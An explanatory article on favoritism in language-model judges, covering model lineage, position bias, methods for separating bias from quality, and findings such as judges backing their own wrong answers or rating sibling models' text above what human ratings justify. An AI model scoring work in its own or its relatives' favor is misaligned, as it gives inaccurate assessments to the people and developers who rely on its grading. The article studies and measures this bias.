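# Favoritism among related language models and the risk of model monocultures

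## Model families, lineage and models that judge other models

Favoritism among related language models is the tendency of a language model, when scoring or choosing between texts, to favor text from itself or its relatives more than the text's quality warrants. This matters because language models now do much of the grading and ranking of texts, including many that other language models wrote. A related subject is algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision makers rely on the same or closely related algorithms, so one model's mistakes and preferences can recur in all their decisions. Most measurements come from models that developers have since replaced, so a figure for GPT-4 or Llama 3 may not hold for the models of late 2026.

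### How a model comes to have relatives

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that a computer uses to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Developers set these numbers in stages, and Qwen3, a model family that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025, went through all of them. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team first trained the models on about 36 trillion tokens of text in 119 languages and dialects. This general training produces a base model, which continues a text fluently but does not yet behave as an assistant. The team then turned its base models into assistants through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more selective set of data, and reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model toward answers that earn a high score.

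Qwen3 came out in eight sizes, from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. Only the two strongest models went through the full course of later training. The other six learned by distillation, in which one model (the student) trains on the output of another (the teacher). They first trained on answers generated by the teachers. Each student then generated its own answers, and training moved its next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's. Distillation took about a tenth of the computing time of the full course.

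Models from the previous generation, Qwen2.5, wrote some of the text used to train the Qwen3 base models. During reinforcement learning, one of them, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored Qwen3's answers against reference answers.

Alibaba published the weights of its Qwen models, so anyone can continue training them. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, made DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B by training the base model Qwen3 8B on reasoning text from its own DeepSeek-R1-0528. Many other developers also build on Qwen. Fortune (2026) quotes a report by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, that describes Qwen as one of the largest foundations of open AI development.

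*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, a paper of November 2026, defines this kind of kinship exactly. The root of a model tree is a model that has not been fine-tuned, and every other model was trained starting from the weights of exactly one parent. Two models with the same parent are siblings. By that definition, the eight sizes of Qwen3 are hardly siblings, since models of different sizes cannot simply share one set of weights. They do share training data, methods and, for the smaller ones, teachers. Research on favoritism uses "sibling" more loosely, for any two models in one developer's family. "Lineage" is the more useful term for descent, whether through weights or through training on another model's output.

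Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One modest family tree starts from IBM's Granite 3.1 and holds 147 models over five generations. The base model has eighteen children. Five are fine-tuned versions, and the rest are quantizations, copies that store the weights at lower precision to save memory. Models in the same tree resembled one another more than random pairs did, but the comparison used their metadata and documentation (licenses, languages, tasks), so it cannot show whether they write alike.

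A public tree also contains only the descent that developers declare. Cursor, which sells a coding assistant, built its Composer 2 model by further training Kimi K2.5, an open base model from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2*. The launch post did not mention Kimi, an omission that a co-founder later conceded, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*. Distillation is even harder to trace, because the student model does not start from the teacher's weights. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models and improve their own models. If the accusation is right, models from these four competing developers share a lineage that their names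 don't reveal.

### How a model judges text

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that assesses texts according to given instructions. It either scores a single text, often against a rubric (a written list of criteria or grades), or compares two texts and picks the better one. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons, made over many questions, that its answers win. Developers report win rates when they release models. For example, the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists win rates on the Arena-Hard V2 test of 6.4% for its 2-billion-parameter assistant and 46.3% for its 8-billion-parameter one.

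Models that judge pairs of texts often favor the text in a particular position, which is known as position bias. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the effect at up to 10 or 15 percentage points, but judges differ considerably. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly preferred the answer it saw first on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could easily be chance. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favored the second text. Its verdict changed on 908 pairs of summaries when the researchers swapped the order, and on 794 of those it chose the second text both times. It chose the first text both times on only one. On the same material, swapping the order changed DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict on only 142 pairs.

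The usual remedy for position bias is to show every pair twice, once in each order. If the two verdicts disagree, the evaluator may record a tie, refuse to count a win, or average the two. Position bias is worst when the candidates are close in quality, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). This is a problem for tests of favoritism, because a clean test needs texts of equal quality. Scoring one text at a time does not get rid of order entirely, since the grades in a rubric also have to be listed in some order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) treats that order as another source of position bias and shuffles the grades for six open-weight judges.

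Both kinds of judge are also used outside benchmarking. The University of Maryland's Smith School (2026) describes employers screening résumés with AI tools while applicants use similar tools to polish them, and Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, point to the same two-sided use in content moderation. In medicine, *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* covers judges that score reports and nursing texts singly and compare discharge summaries in pairs. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* compares judges with human raters on global health questions. GPT-5 gave much lower ratings than the humans, with about a third of their odds of giving a response a higher rating, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave much higher ones, with nearly six times their odds. No judge matched the human raters across all the criteria.

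Researchers also use model judges in their own experiments. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before they answer, used GPT-5.1 both to write answers and to judge them. The researchers counted a win only when the judge chose the same answer in both presentation orders. They also argued that self-preference could not tilt the result, because both answers in every pair came from the same model. That argument works for comparing two set-ups of one model, but it would fail on a leaderboard where GPT-5.1 ranked its own answers against a competitor's.

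### Four preferences that look alike

Suppose Qwen3-8B is the judge, and that it keeps choosing text from Qwen3 models. At least four different preferences could produce this:

- A taste for machine text: the judge favors what any language model writes over what a person writes.
- Self-preference: it favors text from Qwen3-8B over equally good text from other models.
- Family favoritism: it favors text from other Qwen3 models, such as Qwen3-32B, over equally good text from another developer's models.
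- A preference for similar models: it favors text from any model that writes or answers as it does, whether or not the two share a developer or an ancestor.

All four can be present at once, and a single win rate cannot separate them. A judge that favors machine text in general, and not its own in particular, will still choose its own work over a person's nearly every time. That choice may also be correct, if its own work is better. Separating the four requires a comparison across several authors and several judges.

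*AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), a workshop paper and the best-known study in this area, is hard to interpret as evidence that models favor others from their own family. It had models recommend one of two products, one described by a person and the other by a model. GPT-4 chose the product with GPT-4's description 88% of the time, which seems to support the paper's subtitle, that language models "Favor Their Own Generated Content". But two unrelated models chose GPT-4's descriptions at least as often as GPT-4 and its sibling GPT-3.5 (89%) did. Mixtral-8x22B, from the French company Mistral, chose them 95% of the time, and Meta's Llama-3-70B did so 89% of the time. The tiny Qwen1.5-4B was close to indifferent, at 53%.

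The journal version, *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), has a fuller design and a more careful subtitle, which refers to communications generated by language models. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B served as both authors and judges. The material covered 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. For the products, GPT-4 first reduced each human description to a list of features, and the authoring model wrote a new description from that list and the product's title, without seeing the human prose. For the papers, the model read the full text without its abstract and wrote an abstract of roughly the original length. Each judge saw the human and machine versions in both orders.

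The researchers also asked people to choose, without telling them who had written each text. The table gives the share of choices that went to the item with the machine-written text.

| Material | Author of the machine text | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Film summaries | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
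| Paper abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Film summaries | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The argument depends on the human preferences, because *Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) defines the bias as the amount by which the models' preference for machine text exceeds people's. The paper allows that this may be a halo effect, in which a familiar style makes the product itself seem better. The gap is very large for products, modest for abstracts and for GPT-4's film summaries, where people also leaned toward the machine text, and absent for GPT-3.5's film summaries. The human baseline comes from only thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of material, and Laurito and colleagues call it preliminary. It makes the product result hard to dismiss but is too small to establish the size of the smaller gaps.

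Because the same five models wrote and judged, the results also contain a test of self-preference that the original paper did not run. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the counts, 21,828 valid choices, and split each win rate into parts:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma\,[i=j] + e_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the share of comparisons in which judge $j$ chose author $i$'s text over the human one, and $\mu$ is the overall average. $a_i$ is how much the judges overall favor author $i$'s text, $b_j$ is how much judge $j$ favors machine text in general, and $e_{ij}$ is the remaining noise. The bracket equals 1 when author and judge are the same model and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma$ is the bonus for a judge's own text. Across the three kinds of material, $\gamma$ was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). This analysis would almost certainly have detected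 a bonus of five points but could have missed one of three points or less. All five judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time.

The same data provide little evidence about family favoritism, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are the only two models from one developer. They chose each other's text slightly less often than the other terms predict, but one pair is not enough to support a conclusion. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the answer is relevant to its business. The counts are public, so anyone can repeat the calculations.

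The re-analysis also found position bias that looked like a model's dislike of its own work. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions over the human ones only 63% of the time, well below its rate for other authors' text. But order alone decided 72% of those items, compared with 26% of the items with other authors. Among the items where Llama made the same choice in both orders, its own text won 83%, about the same as other authors' text. Showing both orders keeps position bias from favoring either side, but the bias still pulls the win rate toward 50%. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a judge that picks the first text 80% of the time regardless of content and otherwise picks the machine text 90% of the time. The machine text then wins 40% + 18% = 58% of choices, which makes a 90% preference look mild.

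A liking for text similar to their own could explain several of these judges' preferences. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites Wataoka and colleagues, who found that judges favor text with low perplexity, meaning that the judge can easily predict each next word. A model can usually predict its own output easily, and plausibly also the output of a sibling or of an unrelated model with similar training data. The results of *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) are consistent with this explanation, since its judges preferred machine summaries to human ones even when the machine summaries came from other, smaller models.

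Models do not always prefer machine text, though. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), models chose between a human and a machine passage in a given literary style. Without labels, they chose the machine passage 49.5% of the time. This fell to 41.0% when a label credited the machine passage to an award-winning AI, and rose to 60.6% when a label wrongly credited it to a human. A test that names the author therefore measures the judge's reaction to the label along with any preference for the text.

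## Telling favoritism from a correct preference for better work

A win rate measures only how often a judge chooses a text. Testing for favoritism also requires knowing how often a fair judge would have chosen that text on quality alone.

Suppose two models each judge 100 pairs of answers, and each pair contains one of the judge's own answers and one from a rival. The strong model wrote the better answer in 80 pairs, and it chooses its own answer in exactly those 80. The weak model wrote the better answer in 20 pairs, and it chooses its own answer in those 20 and in 15 others. The weak model shows 15 percentage points of favoritism and the strong model shows none, even though the strong model chooses its own answers 80% of the time and the weak model only 35%.

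Subtracting the fair win rate can also mislead, because a judge's errors against itself can cancel its errors in its own favor. Suppose a judge wrote the better answer in 80 of 100 pairs. If it chooses its own answer in 70 of those 80 pairs and in 10 of the other 20, it chooses itself 80 times, just as a fair judge would, even though it wrongly preferred half of its worse answers. Several studies therefore look only at the pairs where the judge's answer is worse.

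Real judges can resemble the strong model in the example. Of the ten judges in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections above other models' by the largest margin. But nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. No significant self-preference remained after controlling for quality and differences between judges.

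### Questions with a checkable answer

The most direct way to establish the quality of an answer is to use questions whose correct answers are known. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used the 500 mathematics problems of MATH500, 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU, and the programming tasks of MBPP+, where running the code shows whether it works. Eleven judge models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families compared their own answers with those of the same seven comparison models, which ranged from the tiny Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

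Only pairs with exactly one correct answer are informative. The researchers calculated two rates from these pairs. The legitimate self-preference ratio is how often a judge's own answer was correct when the judge chose it. The harmful self-preference propensity is how often the judge chose its own answer when that answer was wrong and the rival's was correct.

| Judge | Test | Votes for itself that were correct | Own wrong answers it preferred to a correct rival |
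|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 | 97% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 84% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MBPP+ | 85% | 63% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH500 | 97% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 89% | 73% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MBPP+ | 81% | 44% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH500 | 52% | 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 33% | 30% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MBPP+ | 53% | 44% |

So between 81% and 97% of the two large judges' self-preference was legitimate. The harmful rate can still be high because large models make fewer mistakes. Suppose each of 200 pairs has one correct answer, and the judge wrote it in 190 of them. If the judge chooses its own answer in all 190 and in 8 of the other 10, then 96% of its votes for itself are legitimate, but it has also chosen its own answer in 80% of the pairs where that answer was wrong.

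The 86% for Qwen2.5-72B is less reliable than it looks. It is an unweighted average of the model's rates against seven rivals. Against the five weaker rivals, the model chose its own wrong answer every time, while against GPT-4o and Mistral Small it did so about half the time. A weak rival seldom solves a problem that Qwen2.5-72B gets wrong, so the five 100% rates are probably based on only a few problems. Mahbub and Feng (2025) found the same general pattern in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, with significant harmful self-preference in the more capable judges on reading questions about long documents. They link it to judges recognizing their own text.

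An answer key measures correctness but no other aspect of quality. The method sets aside pairs in which both answers are right, so it would miss a judge that always favored its own wording among correct solutions. It also can't be applied to summaries, advice or product descriptions. Chen, Wei and colleagues expect similar behavior on such tasks, but their experiments can't show it.

### Other judges as the standard

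For open-ended work, researchers often replace the answer key with the opinion of other models. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, start from a simple model of how judge $A$ chooses between its own answer and a rival's:

$$P(A \text{ chooses its own answer}) = \sigma(\delta + b_A)$$

Here $\delta$ is the amount by which the judge's answer is better than the rival's, and $b_A$ is the judge's bias toward its own answer. The function $\sigma$ turns their sum into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. A fair judge would choose the same answer with probability $\sigma(\delta)$. The DBG score, named for the difference between the biased judge and the "gold" one, is the average of

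$$\sigma(\delta + b_A) - \sigma(\delta).$$

In practice, the measure is the win rate a judge gives itself minus the win rate a reference panel gives it. The panel consisted of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and the judges came from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families. The test material was 500 items from each of three sources: AlpacaEval (everyday requests), TruthfulQA (questions that test truthfulness) and a set of German–English translations.

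Subtracting the panel's win rate can reverse a verdict. On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated its own answers against Llama-3.1-70B, giving them a win rate of 52.3% when the panel gave them 54.5%. Comparing only the two models' judgments would have suggested mild self-preference, because Llama gave the same answers 50.0%. Small models showed far more self-preference than large ones. Against the same opponent, Qwen2.5-0.5B had a DBG score of 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B had one of 2.1.

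All of this depends on the panel, and averaging its three judges removes their errors only where those errors point in different directions. A taste that all three share stays in the "gold" judgment. In a check on 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models, the panel preferred the larger model's answer 66% of the time and human annotators preferred it 63% of the time. But the panel and the humans agreed on only 74 of the pairs, and choosing at random at the same rates would have produced agreement on about 54.

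The score also depends on how evenly matched the texts are. With a bias of $b_A = 0.5$, the formula gives a DBG score of 12 points when the two answers are equally good, but only 2 when the judge's own answer is much better ($\delta = 3$). Most seriously, the score doesn't separate bias from bad judgment. A judge that picks at random chooses its own answer half the time. If the panel gives that answer a win rate of 8%, the DBG score is 42 points, almost exactly the figure for Qwen2.5-0.5B, even though the judge shows no favoritism.

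*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) uses much newer models and no separate panel. Eight models answered 620 clinical questions from practicing US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written them. Bias is measured as the average rank that the seven other judges gave an answer, minus the rank its own author gave it. Both ranks are for the same answer, so a model that ranks its own answer highly does not count as biased if the other judges rank it just as highly.

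All eight judges favored their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. The smallest effect was 0.32 places, for Qwen3.8-27B, and the largest was 2.94, for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the judges closely resembled the invented ones above. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other judges also ranked that answer highly, and Claude's measured bias was 0.97 places. Qwen3.5-122B ranked its own answer above only 30.2% of competitors, so a win rate would have hidden its bias of 0.73 places.

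Rankings understate the bias of a model near the top. The other judges already placed Opus's answers about second on average, so Opus could raise them by only about one place, and it raised them by nearly that much. Raw scores can mislead too, because some judges are stricter than others. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher.

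The standard of quality here is again the opinion of other models, and the planned review by physicians is incomplete. A judge with unusual ideas about what makes a good answer will probably write answers that fit them, and will then look biased even if its ideas are better.

### When the judge can't solve the question

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) raises an objection that applies even to tests with an answer key. A model that got a question wrong may be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one. It might then pick at random or go by superficial features, and would often vote for wrong answers, whether its own or another model's. Counting the votes for its own wrong answers as self-preference would mistake an inability to judge the question for favoritism.

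Their control swaps the author. For every question on which the judge's answer was wrong or inferior, they looked for another model whose answer had also lost to the same reference answer. The judge compared each losing answer with that reference, and the researchers subtracted one result from the other:

$$\Delta = P(\text{judge backs its own losing answer}) - P(\text{judge backs a stranger's losing answer})$$

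If a judge picks its own losing answers 50% of the time and unrelated models' losing answers 45% of the time, only the difference of 5 percentage points counts as self-preference.

The team repeated four earlier studies with this control, including both by Chen and colleagues and the one by Mahbub and Feng. Over 37,448 evaluation pairs, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference first measured. Half of the results lost statistical significance, and 44% showed no bias or a bias against the judge's own answers. The cases behind the average differ widely, as this selection shows.

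| Judge | Test | Backs its own losing answer | Excess over a stranger's losing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH500 | 21.4% | −3.8 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 22.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AlpacaEval | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSum) | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

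Qwen2.5-0.5B behaves like the coin-flipping judge. The control also overturns the earlier conclusion about size. For AlpacaEval, Roytburg and colleagues reused the answers and panel judgments published with *Beyond the Surface*. Against Llama-3.1-70B, the excess was about zero for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 3.3 points for the 7B model, 9.2 for the 14B and 11.9 for the 32B. The DBG score fell with size because the smallest models judged almost at random and had many inferior answers of their own to misjudge. Among losing answers alone, the larger models favored their own more often than they favored another model's.

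The control has a weakness, because two answers that lose to the same reference may not be equally bad. GPT-4's stand-ins in the summary test were Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, all newer models. If their losing summaries were better than GPT-4's, the subtraction removed too much, which might explain why GPT-4 seems biased against its own summaries. To check the matching, the researchers used only stand-ins that gave the same wrong answer or only models of similar ability. The results were consistent, though noisier, and excluding models related to the judge changed little. Some of the differences left after the subtraction also rest on very few cases, such as the 20-point excess for Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500, which comes from 20 incorrect examples.

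The control also weakens the case for one proposed remedy. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges backed fewer of their own mistakes when they reasoned in writing before giving a verdict. With unrelated models' mistakes as the baseline, that benefit became inconsistent, and Qwen models often showed more self-preference after reasoning.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested a similar objection on newer models. Its twelve judges decided whether an answer met a single criterion, such as passing a particular software test, and a program determined the correct verdict. The paper measured bias by dividing the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, this ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0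 for GPT-oss-120B and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5's ratio is so high partly because it seldom passed unrelated models' failures, which makes the denominator very small. On IFEval, which checks simple instructions such as avoiding commas, most ratios were close to 1.

A strong model might fail only on hard problems, where any model's mistakes are difficult to spot. To account for this, the researchers grouped the answers by how often all twelve judges misjudged them. GPT-5's ratio was zero in the easiest group but between 7 and 15 in the three harder ones. Claude Sonnet's ratio was above 1 in every group. GPT-oss-120B's fell to 1.1 in the hardest group, which is compatible with no self-preference. Difficulty therefore explains part of the effect for some judges, but not all of it for GPT-5 or Claude.

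### Pairs of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, look at near-ties instead of losses. Twenty models answered 100 AlpacaEval requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote none of the answers, scored each one from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. The researchers measured how often a judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders, and subtracted how often it chose a designated answer in both orders when two other models had written the pair.

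LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of equal pairs, compared with a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of 30.7 points. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a bias of 22.6 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored other models' answers, choosing its own in 19.3% of pairs against a baseline of 42.2%. Eight models favored themselves, nine favored others and three were close to neutral.

Yang and colleagues write in their introduction that stronger models often show more self-preference, but they found no clear linear relation between a model's answer quality and its bias. Thirteen of the models could reliably pick the better of two very unequal answers, yet these capable judges varied in their bias: six favored themselves, four favored others and three were roughly neutral.

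The method may not isolate self-preference. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, twice the margin that defines a tie. Many pairs treated as equal may therefore differ in quality. Three human experts grouped 1,000 answers by quality and agreed with the method on 79.8% of pairs, though the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult cases.

More seriously, the baseline does not remove general tastes in style, as Yang and colleagues intend it to. In a pair written by two models other than the judge, either answer may be the designated one, so a judge's preference for long answers helps the designated answer as often as it hurts it. The baseline is therefore about half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever the judge's tastes. A judge that likes long answers and also writes them will still appear to favor itself.

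### Do the two results conflict?

Roytburg's team and Yang's measured different choices, so their results don't contradict each other. Roytburg's team measured how much more a judge supports its own losing answer than another model's, while Yang's measured how a judge chooses between two answers that seem equally good. Even if most earlier measurements reflected confusion, judges could still have large biases in near-ties, and both studies found strong self-preference in some models and the reverse in others. The teams also tested different models. Most of those in Roytburg's study date from 2024 or earlier, while Yang's set includes many from 2025.

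Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B on AlpacaEval. The model favored its own losing answers by 6.8 points in the first study but leaned away from its own answers by 6.0 points in the second. It may behave differently in the two situations, or the different rivals and standards of quality may account for the change. Either way, its measured self-preference depends on how it is tested.

A stand-in that is better than the judge's own answer makes self-preference look too small, while a judge's preference for its own style can make it look too large when two answers are supposedly equal in quality. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't separate a judge's preference for its own text from a preference for its relatives' text. Separating the two requires several judges and authors from each family and a further adjustment for quality, which is the approach *Who Judges Matters*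 (2026) takes.

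## How much models favor their siblings

Most of the judges researchers have tested favor text from their siblings, usually by a few percentage points. Some show no favoritism, and at least one was harsher on its siblings. *Who Judges Matters* provides the most direct estimate, covering four open-weight families from 2024. On average, a text's win rate was 6.7 points higher when the judge came from the same family as the model that wrote it. An earlier study, which checked models' scores against human ratings, found favoritism in two of its four families.

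### Scores compared with human ratings

*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato et al., 2025) collected answers to 596 prompts in November 2024 from nine models: Claude 2, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B and Mistral Large. About a third of the prompts asked for a summary of a news article, and the rest were questions and instructions. Three trained people rated each of the 5,364 answers on six qualities, including helpfulness, completeness and factual correctness. All nine models then scored the same answers with the same rubric.

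The researchers fitted a regression, a formula that splits each model's score into parts:

$$\tilde S_{idmj} = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S_{idm} + \gamma_j\,[m=j] + \lambda_{F(j)}\,[m \text{ is a sibling of } j] + \eta_d + \epsilon_{idmj}$$

On the left is the score that judge $j$ gave model $m$'s answer to prompt $i$ on quality $d$. The terms on the right are:

- $S_{idm}$ is the average human rating of the same answer, and $\beta_j$ is how closely the judge's scores follow it.
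- $\alpha$ is a general starting level, and $\delta_j$ adjusts it for a strict or lenient judge.
- $\gamma_j$ is self-preference, the extra score a judge gives its own answers.
- $\lambda_{F(j)}$ is family favoritism, the extra score that judges in family $F(j)$ give their siblings' answers. A judge's own answers don't count here, so self-preference can't pass for family favoritism.
- $\eta_d$ allows for qualities on which models generally score higher or lower than people do, and $\epsilon_{idmj}$ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

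Suppose $\beta_j$ is 0.8, $\gamma_j$ is 0.25, and the strictness and starting terms are zero. If people rate two answers at 0.5 each, the judge gives an unrelated model's answer 0.4 and its own answer 0.65.

The Claude and GPT judges gave their siblings higher scores than the human ratings justified, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not. Both GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favored their own answers. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet hardly favored their own answers, though they did favor their siblings', so family favoritism isn't simply a weaker form of self-preference. Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers, mainly on faithfulness to the source text.

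The paper shows its coefficients in a chart and gives only one size in the text, about 0.02 for self-preference. That is small, but average scores mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.0, so a 0.02 bonus could decide a comparison between models as close as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The paper also uses 90% confidence intervals, a looser standard than the usual 95%.

The result depends on how well the human ratings capture quality. The raters gave identical scores 81% of the time, but mostly because nearly everything got a high mark. Their agreement averaged only 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When human ratings are this noisy, part of a good model's quality can show up in the regression as favoritism toward it. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge this risk. The two weakest models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, belong to the two families that showed no family favoritism,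 which is the pattern this error would produce. However, the Claude and GPT favoritism remained when the researchers removed the weakest models from the data.

A preference shared by all models could also look like favoritism, because the regression compares siblings with strangers within each judge's own scores. If every model likes the style of GPT answers more than people do, the GPT judges will appear to favor their family, even though the Claude and Mistral judges share that preference. To test this, the researchers set one family aside at a time and used its judges' average scores in place of the human ratings. The GPT and Claude judges still favored their siblings, so a shared preference is unlikely to explain the whole effect. A separate analysis of older data, with ratings from crowdworkers, also found family favoritism in GPT-4.

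### Comparing different judges on the same text

*Who Judges Matters* tests for shared tastes more directly, by comparing how a family's text does with its own family's judge and with other judges. The families were Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, the last from the Chinese company 01.AI. For each of 194 prompts, one judge from each family compared the answers from every pair of families, in both presentation orders. That makes 9,312 judgments (194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges). No judge saw its own text, so any Qwen text the Qwen judge saw came from a sibling.

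A win counted as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and the researchers averaged the two orders. Let $P(j,c)$ be the average support that judge $j$ gave to text from family $c$. The sixteen averages form a table with a row for each judge and a column for each family of writers. Every comparison hands out exactly one point, so a judge's six pairs produce six points per prompt. Each family appears in three of those pairs. The four averages in a row therefore add up to 6 ÷ 3 = 2, and their mean is 0.5. Each cell can then be written as

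$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + g_{jc}$$

Here $b_c$ is how much the judges as a group prefer family $c$'s text, and $g_{jc}$ is how much more judge $j$ prefers it than the group does. The $b_c$ sum to zero, as do the $g_{jc}$ in each row and column.

The obvious way to look for favoritism is to read along a row, comparing a judge's support for its own family $f$ with its average support for the other three. Because the terms add up to zero, the other three families' terms must sum to $-(b_f + g_{ff})$. The row score is then

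$$(b_f + g_{ff}) + \tfrac{1}{3}(b_f + g_{ff}) = \tfrac{4}{3}(b_f + g_{ff})$$

The quality term $b_f$ is still there, so a strong family's judge looks biased and a weak family's judge looks fair. Reading down a column instead compares four judges on the same family's text. All four cells contain the same $b_f$, which cancels:

$$(b_f + g_{ff}) - (b_f - \tfrac{1}{3}g_{ff}) = \tfrac{4}{3}g_{ff}$$

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Row score | Column score |
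|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

The Qwen judge gave Qwen text 0.620 and the other three families' text an average of 0.460, so the row score is 0.620 − 0.460 = 0.160. The other judges gave Qwen text 0.544, so the column score is only 0.620 − 0.544 = 0.076. The bias appears stronger in the row score because that score doesn't account for the other judges also scoring Qwen text highly.

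The Yi judge looks impartial by row. It gave Yi text 0.497 and the others an average of 0.501, for a score of −0.004. The other judges rated Yi text clearly weaker, at 0.421, so its column score is 0.497 − 0.421 = 0.076, the same as Qwen's. Across the four families, the row scores had a correlation of 0.95 with an estimate of writing strength.

The lift of 6.7 points is the average of the column scores, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 8.4. The lift ranges from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma and differs significantly from zero in all four families.

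### Poor judges can look loyal

The column comparison removes the effect of quality only if all the judges respond to quality equally strongly. A judge that picked at random would give every family 0.5. Since the other judges gave Yi text 0.421, a random Yi judge would have a column score of 0.079, slightly above the real judge's 0.076. A random Gemma judge would score 0.041, about half of the real judge's 0.084. So part of Gemma's apparent favoritism, and perhaps all of Yi's, could come from judges that are poor at telling good answers from bad ones. This can't explain the results for Qwen or Llama, because other judges gave both families more than 0.5, and random choices by their own judges would have produced negative scores.

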